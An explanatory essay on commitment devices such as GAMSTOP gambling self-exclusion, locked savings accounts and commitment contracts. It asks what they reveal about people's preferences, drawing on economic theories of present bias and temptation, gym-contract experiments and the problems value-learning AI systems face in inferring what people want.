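# Commitment devices and self-exclusion as evidence of what people want to want

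## Binding oneself in advance, and what it might show about a person's preferences

A commitment device is an arrangement by which a person restricts or penalises their own later choices to help them follow a plan. People ban themselves from casinos, lock savings away until a date they choose, sign contracts that fine them for smoking, and take a drug that makes them ill if they drink alcohol. Economists find these acts puzzling because someone who can simply follow a plan gains nothing from having fewer options. The acts also interest philosophers and AI researchers because they look like evidence of what a person wants to want, and ordinary behaviour provides little such evidence.

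Suppose a man in Britain bets on his phone on twenty nights out of thirty. The next morning he registers with GAMSTOP, a free scheme that shuts UK residents out of every licensed gambling website and app, and chooses a five-year ban. He did both voluntarily. Anyone who now acts on his behalf, whether his doctor or a piece of software that decides what to put on his screen, has to decide which act to rely on, and as evidence of what. The bets may be good evidence that he enjoys betting, and the ban that he expects to bet again and dreads it. Both can be true, and much confusion comes from treating the two acts as conflicting evidence on a single question.

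### How the devices bind

Self-exclusion is a voluntary ban that removes the option to gamble, and gambling businesses enforce it. The British regulator requires all of them to take part in the GAMSTOP scheme and to update their lists of excluded customers every 24 hours, according to the Gambling Commission's *Self-exclusion with GAMSTOP* (2021). Physical venues also refuse service to people who exclude themselves, usually for between six months and five years, according to the Primary Care Gambling Service's *Self-Exclusion*. GAMSTOP offers minimum periods of six months, one year or five years and lifts none of them early. After the minimum period, according to GAMSTOP's *My exclusion has expired How do I remove it*, the ban continues for seven more years unless the user requests a code and telephones to have it removed, and a 24-hour cooling-off period follows the call.

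During the five years, the man cannot leave the register, so his staying on it is no evidence of his current wishes. During the following seven, he stays on it unless he phones to leave, so a call is fairly strong evidence that he wants to gamble again, but not calling is only weak evidence of anything.

Blocking software also removes options, but the user installs it and the program enforces the block. Gamban's *What Is Self-Exclusion?* advertises an app that blocks more than half a million gambling sites and apps, including illegal ones. Users can get around it by using a second phone without the app.

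Other devices lock up a resource. *Commitment Contracts* (Bryan, Karlan and Nelson, 2009) describes a rural bank in the Philippines that offered savings accounts from which clients could withdraw only after a date they had set or once they had reached a target sum.

A commitment contract leaves the option in place and attaches a penalty to it. Smokers deposited their own money in another account in the Philippines and lost it if they failed a urine test six months later. The bank enforced the contract, but a smoker could get out of it on any day by smoking and giving up the money. Disulfiram, sold as Antabuse, interferes with the way the body breaks down alcohol, so that a drink brings on a highly unpleasant reaction. This reaction needs no outside enforcement, and the drinker can avoid it by not taking the tablets and waiting for the effect to wear off.

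Whether any of these arrangements is a commitment device depends on the person's motive as well as the terms. Bryan and colleagues tried to write a one-line definition but could not, because the same transaction can serve different ends. Someone who buys a long gym membership may want to force himself to go, or may want the lower price. Someone may take out a loan to get cash today or to be obliged to put money aside every month. Under Bryan and colleagues' definition, the arrangement must aim mainly to help a person carry out a plan that he might otherwise wreck, and it must have no strategic purpose towards anyone else. If the gambler registered because his wife had threatened to leave him, his ban does not meet this definition, although his entry in the register looks the same as everyone else's. An observer therefore needs to know the motive before treating the choice as evidence of what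 a person wants to want, and records of choices do not usually contain it.

Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2010), in *Commitment Devices*, distinguish hard commitments from soft ones. A hard device imposes a material penalty or removes the option. A soft one works mainly through psychological consequences, such as guilt or the discomfort of breaking a promise. Their earlier paper contrasts a savings account that forfeits interest when the client misses a monthly instalment with an ordinary account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". Many everyday commitments are closer to the soft kind, such as keeping no alcohol in the house or going out for the evening with a fixed amount of cash. Soft commitments seem to be more common, and they are harder for economic theory to explain.

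Commitment devices range from soft to hard, and it is easy to misjudge where one falls. A five-year GAMSTOP ban is softer than it sounds, because the system matches the personal details a customer types in, and the Gambling Commission warns that minor changes to those details may let an excluded person through. Users promise not to try this, but the ban is partly soft for anyone willing to break that promise. Disulfiram is soft each morning until the drinker swallows the tablet, and hard after that. These differences matter because accepting a device that one could easily evade shows less resolve than accepting one that would really hurt.

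### First-order preferences, meta-preferences and present bias

A first-order preference is a preference between things or actions, such as gambling tonight or staying at home. A meta-preference is a preference about which first-order preferences to have or to act on. A smoker who lights a cigarette while wishing he did not want it has a first-order preference for smoking and a meta-preference against that preference.

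Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) bases an account of personhood on people's desires about their own desires. Course notes from Pomona College set out his distinctions. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for a drug, to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take it. He has a second-order desire but lacks what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, which is a desire that a particular desire be the one that makes him act. The unwilling addict has such a volition but takes the drug anyway. The willing addict is delighted with his condition. Frankfurt's third addict, the "wanton", may have conflicting desires, but he has no view about which of them should make him act.

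Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards and costs, which makes people reverse earlier plans when the time comes to act on them. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) give a standard example of someone who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but also prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day arrives, he takes the $100.

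How a person responds to a coming reversal in his preferences depends on whether he foresees it. A sophisticated person fully foresees it and may pay to prevent it. A naive person expects to keep to his plan and sees no use for a commitment device. A partially naive person knows he has a problem but underestimates it, so he is the most likely to buy a device that is too weak, fail anyway, and pay the penalty as well. The people who sign up for commitment devices are therefore not a representative sample of people with self-control problems, and not signing up is poor evidence that someone is content with how he behaves.

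### Why counting behaviour gives the wrong answer

Friends and doctors aren't the only ones who face this puzzle. It also matters for value learners, which are AI systems that infer what people value and then act on the inference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) presents a technical report by Nate Soares on building machines that learn what to value, given how poorly a formal specification may fit what people intended. The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes the basic recipe as observing what the user says and does, inferring the user's preferences, and then trying to make the world better by those preferences. One common method for inferring preferences is inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from a person's actions to the rewards the person is pursuing. It needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how preferences turn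 into actions. The simplest assumption is that people mostly do what they prefer but occasionally make random mistakes.

Suppose the gambler acts on his real preference nine times in ten and slips one time in ten, and the learner starts with no opinion either way. If he prefers gambling, his twenty nights of betting went to plan, while his ten nights at home and his ban were eleven slips. If he prefers not to gamble, eleven choices went to plan and twenty were slips. A slip is one-ninth as likely as a choice that goes to plan, so the odds that he prefers gambling are nine to the ninth power, about 387 million to one. Without the ban, they would be nine to the tenth power, about 3.5 billion to one, so his five-year ban counts exactly as much as one more evening at home. If the example is changed from betting to a drug, the learner concludes that the addict wants the drug, and becomes more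 confident of this as the addiction gets worse.

A more sophisticated learner would give the signature more weight, because five years without betting is an enormous sacrifice for a man who likes to bet. But a consistently rational man who preferred to stay at home would do so without a ban. As long as the behavioural model allows only rational choice and random slips, neither a preference for betting nor a preference for staying at home explains why anybody signs.

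Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model might predict every cigarette and still fail to identify what this person values. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) likewise warns that naive use of inverse reinforcement learning can grossly mislead an analyst about the goals of a person with two conflicting decision systems. More data of the same kind does not solve the problem. Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of behaviour leads to perfect imitation of it, mistakes included, and that only an explicit account of the mistakes can allow a machine to identify which parts of the behaviour to leave out. In his words, the error model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." Commitment devices are relevant because people who use them seem to mark some of their own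 behaviour as a mistake in advance, at some sacrifice to themselves.

### Four claims a device might support

Whether they really do so depends on which of several things the observer wants to establish. The gambler's signature might support any of these:

1. He foresees that he may gamble if nothing stops him.
2. He prefers the outcome in which he does not gamble.
3. He disowns the desire to gamble, and would rather not have it.
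4. His restraint deserves priority over his betting when someone else has to choose between them.

The easiest thing to infer from a binding commitment is that the person foresaw they might not keep to their plan, since someone certain of keeping to it would have no reason to restrict themselves. But this inference can fail. The person may have signed up to placate someone, misjudged what the arrangement was worth to them, or wanted something that came with the restriction. Bryan and colleagues point out that savers in the Philippines may have put up with a locked account because it was labelled for their goals. Experiments that vary the offer can distinguish these explanations.

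It is a bigger step to conclude that a gambler who excludes himself prefers the restrained outcome, partly because the scheme offers so few options. A man who would like to place a small bet on Saturdays and none in the week cannot register that wish with GAMSTOP, which offers only a full ban lasting at least six months. His ban shows that, when he signed up, he thought not gambling at all was better than gambling as he had been, but not that it was his ideal. He may also have changed his mind by the third year, and he can show whether he has only if the scheme gives him a way to do so. What people do once they are free to leave is therefore much stronger evidence of whether they prefer restraint than the number who sign up.

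Self-exclusion is weaker evidence that people disown a desire than the phrase "want to want" suggests. A poker player may love the game, love loving it, and ban himself because the mortgage is due. Frankfurt's wanton could sign up for a ban too. If he wants to keep his money more in the morning and wants to gamble more at night, the morning desire is enough to make him sign, whether or not he has any view about his own desires. Jun Hyun Ji's *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (2026) opens with a wife who is upset about the undone dishes. Her husband asks why she did not just tell him to do them, and she answers that he should want to. Clean dishes would satisfy a preference about outcomes, but she wants him to have a certain preference. A ban can likewise deliver only the outcome. With no site open to him, a gambler who stays home is not choosing home over betting,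 so his evenings there do not show whether he has become the person he hoped to be. To learn whether he disowns the desire to gamble, one more or less has to ask him.

Whether the earlier choice to bind oneself should take priority is a normative question, and counting how many people sign up does not settle it. Bryan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a runner named Rachel, who is about to start a ten-mile training session and signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks. The contract can harm her if it is too weak, because she then walks and loses the money. It can also harm her if it works. Memories of pain fade, so Rachel may know better at mile seven than at the start how much running hurts, and the contract would then hold her to a misjudgement. Her two choices conflict, and the choices alone do not show when she was better informed. The gambler's case has the same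 structure, although it is easier to distrust the choice he makes with the phone in his hand. Higher-order wishes have no automatic authority either. The Pomona College notes include a prompt for students to think of someone who would be freer acting on the desires he wishes he lacked. One example might be a young man who blocks every music site because he believes he ought to want to be an accountant.

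An observer can give the ban some weight without treating it as decisive. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) takes this approach to meta-preferences in its proposal for AI systems whose actions can change what their users want. Meta-preferences limit which policies the system may use in pursuing the user's well-being, including how far it may shift the user's preferences, but do not define what the system should maximise. The gambler's ban could then be reason enough for a system to stop showing him odds, even while it remained unsure whether a life without betting was best for him.

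## What theories of choice say a wish for restriction proves

A person who can simply follow his plans gains nothing from losing options, so anyone who asks to be banned from a casino must differ from him in some way. His preferences may shift as the evening approaches, or he may be worse off just having the casino open to him. He may also have misjudged what he was signing. Economists have theories of all three, and his request supports different conclusions under each.

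### Preferences that shift as the date approaches

Robert Strotz was the first economist to formalise a theory of commitment. His *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955) describes a person who plans his spending over many dates and gives the enjoyment at each date a weight. The weight can depend on the calendar date, as when someone looks forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday. It can also depend on how far away the date is, which shrinks every day. Strotz proved that someone who keeps reconsidering his plan will stick to it only if the weight falls by the same proportion for every extra day of delay, so that a delay of t days multiplies the value by kᵗ for some constant k. Such a person compares 1957 with 1958 in the same way in 1956 as he will in 1957, so he has no reason to revise his plan. Strotz called this the harmony case, and a person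 in it never wants to precommit.

David Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) describes people outside the harmony case with a formula that Phelps and Pollak had used for altruism between generations. This "quasi-hyperbolic" formula gives the present a weight of 1 and a moment t periods away a weight of βδᵗ, where δ is a constant discount factor and β is a number below 1 that multiplies all future utility. When someone compares two future dates, β applies to both and cancels out, so he plans patiently. Once the nearer date arrives, β lowers only the later date's weight, and he may change his mind.

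Suppose a night at the casino gives a gambler 10 units of enjoyment that evening and takes away 15 the next day. If β is 0.6, the value Laibson used to draw his curve, and there is no other discounting, the night is worth 10 − 0.6 × 15 = 1 to him that evening, so he goes. The day before, the enjoyment and the loss are both in the future, so β applies to both and the night is worth 0.6 × (10 − 15) = −3. He therefore wants the casino to bar him, and he would give up as much as 3 units of enjoyment that day to arrange it.

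A second gambler is impatient but consistent. He multiplies value by 0.6 for each day of delay, so on the evening itself the night is worth 10 − 9 = 1 to him too, and he goes. The day before, it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.36 × 15 = 0.6, so he is looking forward to it and would refuse a ban. The two men gamble on the same evenings, so we could not distinguish them by their gambling records, however long, but we could by offering them a ban. This seems to be the best reason to treat commitment devices as evidence.

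Strotz also thought that people who bind themselves should expect to regret it, at least for a while, since otherwise binding themselves would have had no purpose. A gambler who regrets his self-exclusion has therefore not shown that he was wrong to sign up for it. Strotz himself had his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, and gave up the interest he could have earned.

The start date of a restriction matters a good deal. Strotz noticed that people like to schedule austerity for later, and that the US Army attracted volunteers by starting their service with a furlough. Similarly, a present-biased gambler who is offered a ban at the casino door would rather it began tomorrow, because he still gives tonight full weight, and tomorrow evening he will give the same answer. People can also bind themselves for the sake of the present. A man who buys a car with nothing to pay for two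 months has committed his later income to today's pleasure, so a self-imposed constraint doesn't always express a person's more patient side.

### Why uncertainty should make demand rare

If that were the whole theory, everyone who understood their present bias would want a ban whenever one was easy to get. Strotz saw that most people do not behave this way, and he attributed this to uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities. People also pay to keep their options open.

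The economist David Kreps formalised the wish for flexibility in 1979, and Dean (2022) sets out his model in *Temptation and Self Control*, a set of lecture slides. Kreps looked at choices between menus, where a menu is a set of options from which the person will choose later. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = Σ μ(s) × max u(x, s),

where s is a state of the world, μ(s) is its probability, and the maximum runs over the options x in A. In words, the person takes the best available option in each state and averages over the states. Adding an option can raise this number or leave it alone, but can never lower it, so someone who fits Kreps's model never wants a ban.

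Real people presumably have both motives, and the casino example can include both if we add a probability p that the night is special, perhaps because an old friend is in town, and gives 18 instead of 10. Without a ban, the gambler goes whether or not the night is special. From the day before, going on an ordinary night is a mistake that loses him 5, while going on a special one gains him 18 − 15 = 3. A ban therefore improves his prospects by 5 − 8p, multiplied by the usual 0.6, which is positive only if p is below 0.625. Even a small inconvenience narrows that range. If signing up involves trouble worth 1 unit that day, he declines once p exceeds about 0.42.

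A ban applies on both kinds of night, and only the gambler can judge which kind it is. A fine can deter him on ordinary nights and still let him gamble on special ones. Suppose he owes 2 units the next day whenever he gambles. Gambling on an ordinary night is then worth 10 − 0.6 × 17 = −0.2 to him that evening, so he stays at home. On a special night it is worth 18 − 10.2 = 7.8, so he goes and pays the fine, and even as judged the day before, he comes out ahead by 1. He would prefer this fine to a ban at any value of p above zero. Someone who turns down a ban may therefore strongly want restraint, but in a form that nobody has offered him.

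In *Why Don't Present-Biased Agents Make Commitments?*, Laibson (2015) turns Strotz's remark into a calculation. He counts only pure restrictions as commitment, without tax breaks or other benefits, and observes that markets have produced very little of it without help from behavioural economists or their students. His example is a chore that takes an hour. The effort costs $20 on average, with a standard deviation of about $11.55 from day to day, and each day of delay costs another $5, roughly what a household earning $61,000 loses per day by not joining a retirement plan with employer contributions. A person with a β of 0.7 and perfect foresight knows that he will procrastinate but still prefers to leave the date open, because a fixed deadline might fall on a day when the effort costs him far more than usual.

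When the burden of the chore varies less, the same person does commit. But if setting up the contract takes $5 worth of money and hassle, most of the remaining demand disappears. Laibson calls commitment "a hothouse flower" that survives only under special conditions, though he notes that this is one kind of task and that people may still use free devices. A gambling ban looks like a favourable case because GAMSTOP is free and people seem rarely to need to place a bet urgently, whereas an hour of free time can easily become precious.

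In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) prove a more general version of the result. In one example, the cost of a useful act such as going to the gym is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the cost exceeds the benefit at least a fifth of the time, nobody who believes his β to be 0.8 or higher wants a commitment contract of any kind. They also find that when uncertainty is high enough to make contracts unattractive, people who think they are more present-biased like the contracts less, because they expect to fail anyway and pay the penalty on top. So the people who ask for a contract may not be those with the most self-knowledge or the most serious problem.

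If theory predicts so little demand, the signatures that do appear may be mistakes. People misjudge unfamiliar offers, and Carrera and colleagues show that even unbiased mistakes distort a yes-or-no choice. Suppose 5 people in 100 want a contract and everybody has a one-in-ten chance of choosing wrongly. On average, 4.5 of the 5 sign, along with 9.5 of the other 95. Take-up is 14 per cent, but about two-thirds of the signers do not want the contract.

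### Almost knowing oneself

So far the gambler has known his own β. Now suppose he believes it is 0.65 when it is really 0.6. He expects an evening at the casino to tempt him, since 10 − 0.65 × 15 = 0.25, so he sees a use for a commitment device. Somebody offers him a contract with a fine of 1, payable the day after he gambles. He calculates that the evening will then be worth 10 − 0.65 × 16 = −0.4, concludes he will resist, and signs. When the evening comes, it is worth 10 − 0.6 × 16 = 0.4, so he gambles and pays the fine.

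Heidhues and Kőszegi (2009), in *Futile Attempts at Self-Control*, build a theory of such failures. The person in their theory wants restraint but no more than necessary, so he picks the smallest penalty he thinks will work. If he is even slightly too optimistic, that penalty is too small. In the table, the gambler sets his own fine. The table shows his loss by the standards he held the day before, leaving out the common factor of 0.6.

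| What he believes β to be | Fine he thinks is just enough | What happens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | none | he gambles | 5.00 |
| 0.65 | 0.39 | he gambles and pays | 5.39 |
| 0.61 | 1.40 | he gambles and pays | 6.40 |
| 0.60 (correct) | 1.67 | he stays at home | 0 |

The most optimistic of these men thinks he will stay at home unaided and loses only the cost of the night. As his self-knowledge improves, he sets larger fines and loses more, until he gets β exactly right. Heidhues and Kőszegi conclude that a man can be worst off when his belief is very close to the truth but gives the true value no probability. Teaching people about their present bias could therefore harm them if it doesn't go far enough. The result depends on how definite the belief is. If a man gives some probability to β being 0.6, he becomes better off, or at least no worse off, as that probability rises.

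It also depends on how finely people can adjust the restriction. In Heidhues and Kőszegi's example of casino exclusion lists, a gambler chooses how far from her home to exclude herself, and the penalty for gambling is the journey to the nearest casino that will still let her in. If she is slightly too optimistic about her self-control, she chooses a distance that is slightly too short and ends up making the journey. They point out that when only a few levels of restriction are available, a person who nearly understands herself will often end up with one that is strong enough. GAMSTOP's users may therefore benefit from having no option milder than a full ban.

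In this theory, the gambler's breach shows only that he misjudged β by 0.05. His view from the day before hasn't changed, though an observer who sees him pay his fine of 1 might infer that he liked gambling enough to pay extra for it. Errors of that size would hardly be surprising, since Carrera and colleagues estimate that members of one gym had an average β of 0.55 but believed it was 0.84.

### Wanting the ban while expecting to stay at home

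In Strotz's theory, a ban is useful only because it changes what the person does. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer dropped that assumption in *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001). The person in their model has the same preferences in the morning and the evening but dislikes being tempted. In their example, someone who wants the vegetarian lunch and knows that the hamburger will be on the menu would rather go to a restaurant that does not serve it.

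Their formula uses two rankings. The first, u, measures how good each option would be if he could commit to it in advance, and the second, v, measures how tempting it is. The value of a menu A is

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where each maximum runs over everything on the menu. The first part finds the option he will choose, which is a compromise between judgement and urge. The second part subtracts the pull of the most tempting thing available. If he gives in to that thing, the two v terms cancel and he gets its u. If he resists, he gets the u of the better option but pays the difference in temptation, which Gul and Pesendorfer interpret as the cost of self-control.

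Suppose staying at home has a u of 5 and a v of 0, and the casino has a u of 0 and a v of 3. If he can only stay at home, the evening is worth 5. If he can do either, he stays at home, because 5 is more than 3, but resisting the casino lowers the evening's value to 5 − 3 = 2. If he can only go to the casino, the evening is worth 3 − 3 = 0. The ban therefore adds 3 to the value of his evening, even though he would have stayed at home without it. A researcher who compared his gambling before and after he signed up would see no benefit from the ban.

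If the casino's v is 6 instead, the man goes when both options are open, because 6 is more than 5, and the evening is worth 0. The ban is now worth 5. Both versions of this man sign the same form. They would differ if asked whether they would rather have a free choice that evening or no alternative to the casino. The first man prefers the free choice, 2 to 0, and the second does not care. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that ranking home alone first, the free choice second and the casino alone last identifies a person who resists temptation with effort. No exclusion scheme has people compare the last two. Laboratory experimenters can, and according to Dean, Séverine Toussaert found people who paid to remove a temptation that nearly all of them expected to resist.

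Gul and Pesendorfer's theory rests on a restrictive assumption called set betweenness: if someone likes menu A at least as much as menu B, he must like the combined menu no more than A and no less than B. This implies that only the most tempting option does any harm. A gambler who finds the betting shop on the corner at least as tempting as his phone would gain nothing from blocking the phone while the shop stayed open. That seems wrong for anyone who finds two temptations more tiring than one. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations might accumulate or strike at random, and say they excluded such cases to stay close to the standard theory. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) argues that this exclusion is too restrictive and replaces set betweenness with weaker conditions. In both versions, an option that a person never takes can still make him worse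 off.

Gul and Pesendorfer's theory also gives a less discouraging result for people who almost know themselves. Heidhues and Kőszegi add mistaken beliefs to the theory and find that too small a penalty can still do harm, but that a person who is nearly right about himself now benefits. Because a penalty makes the casino less tempting as well as making a visit less likely, he chooses a larger penalty than the bare minimum, which leaves some margin for error.

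### What signing up supports

The first of the four claims was that the gambler foresees that he may gamble if nothing stops him. In the theories of Strotz and Laibson, signing does imply this if he understands the offer, because a ban that would not change his behaviour is worth nothing to him. Even the partially naive man who set his fine too low was right that he would gamble without one. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, signing does not imply it, because someone certain of keeping to his plan may still want a ban if he is tired of resisting temptation.

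The second claim, that he prefers the outcome in which he does not gamble, is the best supported. It follows in both kinds of theory, provided that he has not misvalued the offer and wants nothing else that comes with it. But the gambler with special nights signs when p is 0.3, because 5 − 8 × 0.3 = 2.6, which is above zero. On three nights in ten, the ban then keeps him from an evening he would have endorsed the day before, had he known what it would be like, so it would be wrong to count every blocked visit as a mistake avoided.

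None of these theories requires the third claim, that the gambler disowns his desire to gamble. The present-biased gambler ranks evenings differently at different times. Gul and Pesendorfer's gambler has a ranking of evenings, u, and a measure of temptation, v, but no ranking of his own desires. The values of u and v do not show that he wishes he had no desire to gamble, because u compares staying at home with going out, and a man with the same values could be proud of his taste for roulette.

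A gambler who asked for a pill to remove his craving would in a sense have a desire about a desire, but the model already explains the request. A pill that reduced the casino's v from 3 to 0 would raise the value of an open evening from 2 to 5, exactly as a ban does. The present-biased gambler has reason to prefer a pill that raised his β to 1, since it would keep him at home on ordinary nights and let him out on special ones. Both men would want to change their desires only as a means to better evenings, whereas the wife in Ji's example cares about the desire itself, that is, whether her husband wants to do the dishes.

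Some theorists include meta-preferences, or preferences over preferences, in their models. Nehring (2006) uses them to explain self-control, and Ji treats a meta-preference as a separate object, partly because choices between menus depend so heavily on what people think of the outcomes. These models show that a meta-preference can be described precisely, but not that a person who bans himself has one, since the simpler theories fit his ban equally well.

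The fourth claim, that his restraint deserves priority, does not follow from any of them. When temptation in Gul and Pesendorfer's theory becomes too strong to resist, the person behaves exactly as Strotz's theory predicts, but the two theories differ on whether a ban makes him better off. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory it clearly does, because there is only one set of preferences to satisfy, while in Strotz's the gain is not clear-cut, because the man at the casino door loses something he wants. Data on his choices cannot decide between two theories that predict the same choices, and Strotz left open which of the man's successive selves should have authority.

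### What declining supports

Declining a ban proves much less than signing one. A fully naive gambler with a β of 0.6 sees tomorrow's night of gambling as a loss of 5 and believes he will still see it that way tomorrow evening. He expects to stay at home and sees no use for a ban, but when the evening comes, he goes. Laibson (2018) says in a lecture that naive people "prefer freedom", all else equal, but that preference is not evidence that they are happy with how they use their freedom.

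Other people decline commitment devices because they can manage without them. Ainslie, in *"Eyes Open" Self-Control*, argues that willpower is a kind of bargaining between a person's present and future selves, in which the person treats today's choice as a prediction of later ones. In the casino example, going tonight is worth 1 to the gambler if he considers tonight alone. But if he believes that going tonight means going next time as well, he must add the −3 at which he now values that later visit, which makes the total −2. He therefore stays at home without a device, and his β doesn't change. Strotz thought that upbringing has a similar effect, because it teaches people to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate.

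Others forgo commitment because they need flexibility or have given up. Heidhues and Kőszegi note that a person who is much too pessimistic about himself may decide that effective restraint costs too much and buy none. Some people may find no commitment device to buy. Laibson pointed out in 1997 that American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract whose penalty exceeds the other party's loss, and a friend loses nothing when a man breaks his promise to save more. A person who foresees his lapses and cannot prevent them may plan around them. He might not put money aside on Thursday because he knows he will bet it on Friday, and so appear not to care about saving.

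Restrictions can also exist where nobody wanted them. In *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018), Laibson suggests that naive people may join organisations that restrict their members simply because those members have tended to do well. If so, living under a constraint doesn't show that a person wants it, any more than living without one shows that they don't.

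Refusing a ban is only weak evidence that a gambler is content, as some invented figures show. Suppose that, the day before they gamble, 60 out of 100 regular gamblers would rather stay at home and the other 40 are content to go. If 10 of the 60 accept a ban and none of the 40 do, then 50 of the 90 who decline would still rather stay at home. That is 56 per cent, compared with 60 per cent of the whole group before the offer.

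## Experiments that test why people accept restrictions

According to the theories, people might sign a commitment contract for several reasons, including by mistake, but the theories don't establish how common each reason is. Experimenters can find out, at least roughly, by varying the offer. People who sign because they foresee their own lapses should accept restrictions that push them towards their plans and refuse ones that push the other way. Demand should be strongest among those who do lapse, and it should persist as people gain experience and when the contract carries a modest price.

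### Committing to go more and to go less

Carrera and colleagues recruited 1,248 members of a private university's gym in the American Midwest, who had visited about seven times on average in the previous four weeks. In an online session, members chose between $80 outright and $80 only if they went to the gym on at least 12 days in the next four weeks. The conditional payment could never exceed the fixed one, so a member who understood the offer had no reason to prefer the conditional payment except to make themselves go, though someone certain of going anyway might not care which they took. About two-thirds of the members also made this choice with thresholds of 8 and 16 days. Everyone also chose between $80 outright and $80 only if they stayed below the threshold.

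| Threshold (visits in four weeks) | Accepted the contract to reach it | Accepted the contract to stay below it | Accepted "below" among those who accepted "reach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 | 32% | 27% | 43% |

A few people may have good reasons to want fewer visits, such as an approaching exam, but it is much harder to explain why anyone would want to be held both above and below 12 visits. If the two choices had been unrelated, about 15 per cent of members would have accepted both contracts at that threshold. About 21 per cent did, so members who accepted one contract were more likely to accept its opposite.

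Valuation errors would produce this pattern, because people who misjudge unfamiliar offers will sometimes accept contracts that are bad for them, whether for more exercise or less, and those who make the largest errors will accept the most of both. Some people may also accept because they like saying yes, feel pressure to, or assume that a university would not offer them something worthless. The more specific pressure that researchers usually worry about, in which participants guess what the experimenter hopes for and oblige, fits less well here because no single guess would lead someone to commit to both more exercise and less.

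Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result either. About 95 per cent of the members answered two numeracy questions correctly, and only 3.5 per cent failed an attention check. When Carrera and colleagues excluded everyone who failed a check or turned down free money, acceptance of the "below" contracts fell only from 31 to 30 per cent. Members who expected to go often thought they were more likely to meet the "reach" contract and less likely to meet the "below" contract, so they had apparently understood both. Members who expected to exceed a limit by two or even four visits accepted it nearly as often as everyone else, so they were not just agreeing to what they would have done anyway.

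The design may have encouraged errors. The computer picked one question for each participant to carry out, and in the first two waves of the study, the contract questions and several others together had a 1 per cent chance of being picked. Participants were told only that smaller amounts were more likely to come up. They may not have thought much about an $80 contract that would probably never take effect, and people might make fewer mistakes when a contract they sign is certain to bind them.

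The contract changed behaviour when it took effect. In the third wave, the researchers randomly assigned some members to the 12-visit condition, whether or not they had wanted it. Among the half who had wanted it, the condition added 3.51 visits over the four weeks and raised the share who reached 12 visits from 22 to 65 per cent. Among those who had turned it down, it added 4.04 visits. These results show that people will go to the gym for $80, but they do not suggest that the members who wanted the contract needed the incentive more.

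### A separate measure of the wish for help

To find out who wanted help going to the gym, Carrera and colleagues used a measure that valuation errors would distort less. They called it the behaviour change premium and derived it from questions about ordinary payments per visit, with no threshold or penalty.

Members first forecast how often they would visit over the four weeks with no payment, and then with payments ranging from $1 to $12 a visit. For each rate, they also stated the fixed sum that would be worth as much to them as the payments. The computer could then draw a fixed sum at random. If that sum was higher than the stated value, the member received it. Otherwise, the member received the payment per visit. Members do best by answering honestly under this rule, because anyone who overstates the value may end up with the payments when the fixed sum was worth more to him.

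Now consider a member with no self-control problem who expects to go about 12 times. An extra dollar per visit is worth about $12 to her. It may also get her to the gym once more, but that adds almost nothing to the value, because if she is only just willing to go for the extra dollar, the visit is worth hardly more to her than the trouble of making it. A member who expects to go less than she would like has a second reason to want the dollar, since it will push her to make visits that she already wants to make. She will therefore value it at more than $12, and the excess is the premium. In symbols, for a rise in the payment from p to p + Δ,

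premium = [w(p + Δ) − w(p)] / Δ − [a(p) + a(p + Δ)] / 2,

where w is the sum she considers equivalent to the payments and a is the number of visits she forecasts.

On average, members forecast 11.5 visits without payment and 12.92 at $1 a visit. They valued the $1 payments at $18.30, a premium of about $6 over the $12.21 implied by the midpoint of those forecasts. Carrera and colleagues suspected that some of this premium reflected a general liking for any incentive, so they left out the increase from $0 to $1 and averaged over the later increases, where the premium was $1.20 for each extra dollar of payment. Members expected each extra dollar to bring about two-thirds of a visit, so they were in effect willing to pay about $1.78 for every additional visit by their future selves.

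The average premium is fairly reliable even if individual answers are poor, because some members' overvaluations offset others' undervaluations. Mistakes in yes-or-no choices don't cancel out like this. Any one member's premium is noisy, and a third of the individual values were negative.

The positive average means that gym members partly knew they would go less than they wanted. Yet members with higher premiums were hardly more likely to accept contracts. A rise of one standard deviation in the premium, which is a large difference between people, went with a rise of only about 3 percentage points in acceptance. The link was no stronger among members who had not also accepted a "below" contract. But the more members overestimated their future attendance, the more likely they were to sign.

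Carrera and colleagues then tested the effect of showing members their own past attendance. Before answering any questions in the later waves, a random half of the members looked at a graph of their visits over the past twenty weeks and estimated their weekly average. They also learned that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. The information raised the premium by $1.36, from 66 cents among members who got no information, and lowered acceptance of the "reach" contracts by 8 percentage points, from 52 per cent. The informed members wanted more help but were less willing to take it in this form, presumably because they now doubted they would reach the threshold. In the first wave, where members saw only the graph, neither their forecasts nor their choices changed.

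### How much the signers lost

Without payment, members forecast 11.5 visits and made 7.2. At $7 a visit, they forecast 17.7 and made 13.3. The gap between forecast and behaviour indicates how much they overestimated their self-control, and the premium indicates how much of the problem they foresaw. Combining the two in a model of present bias gives an average β of 0.55, while members believed theirs was 0.84. They therefore fore­saw a shortfall of 0.16 from perfect consistency (a β of 1), about a third of the true shortfall of 0.45. The figures were similar among those who accepted the 12-visit contract, at 0.50 and 0.81.

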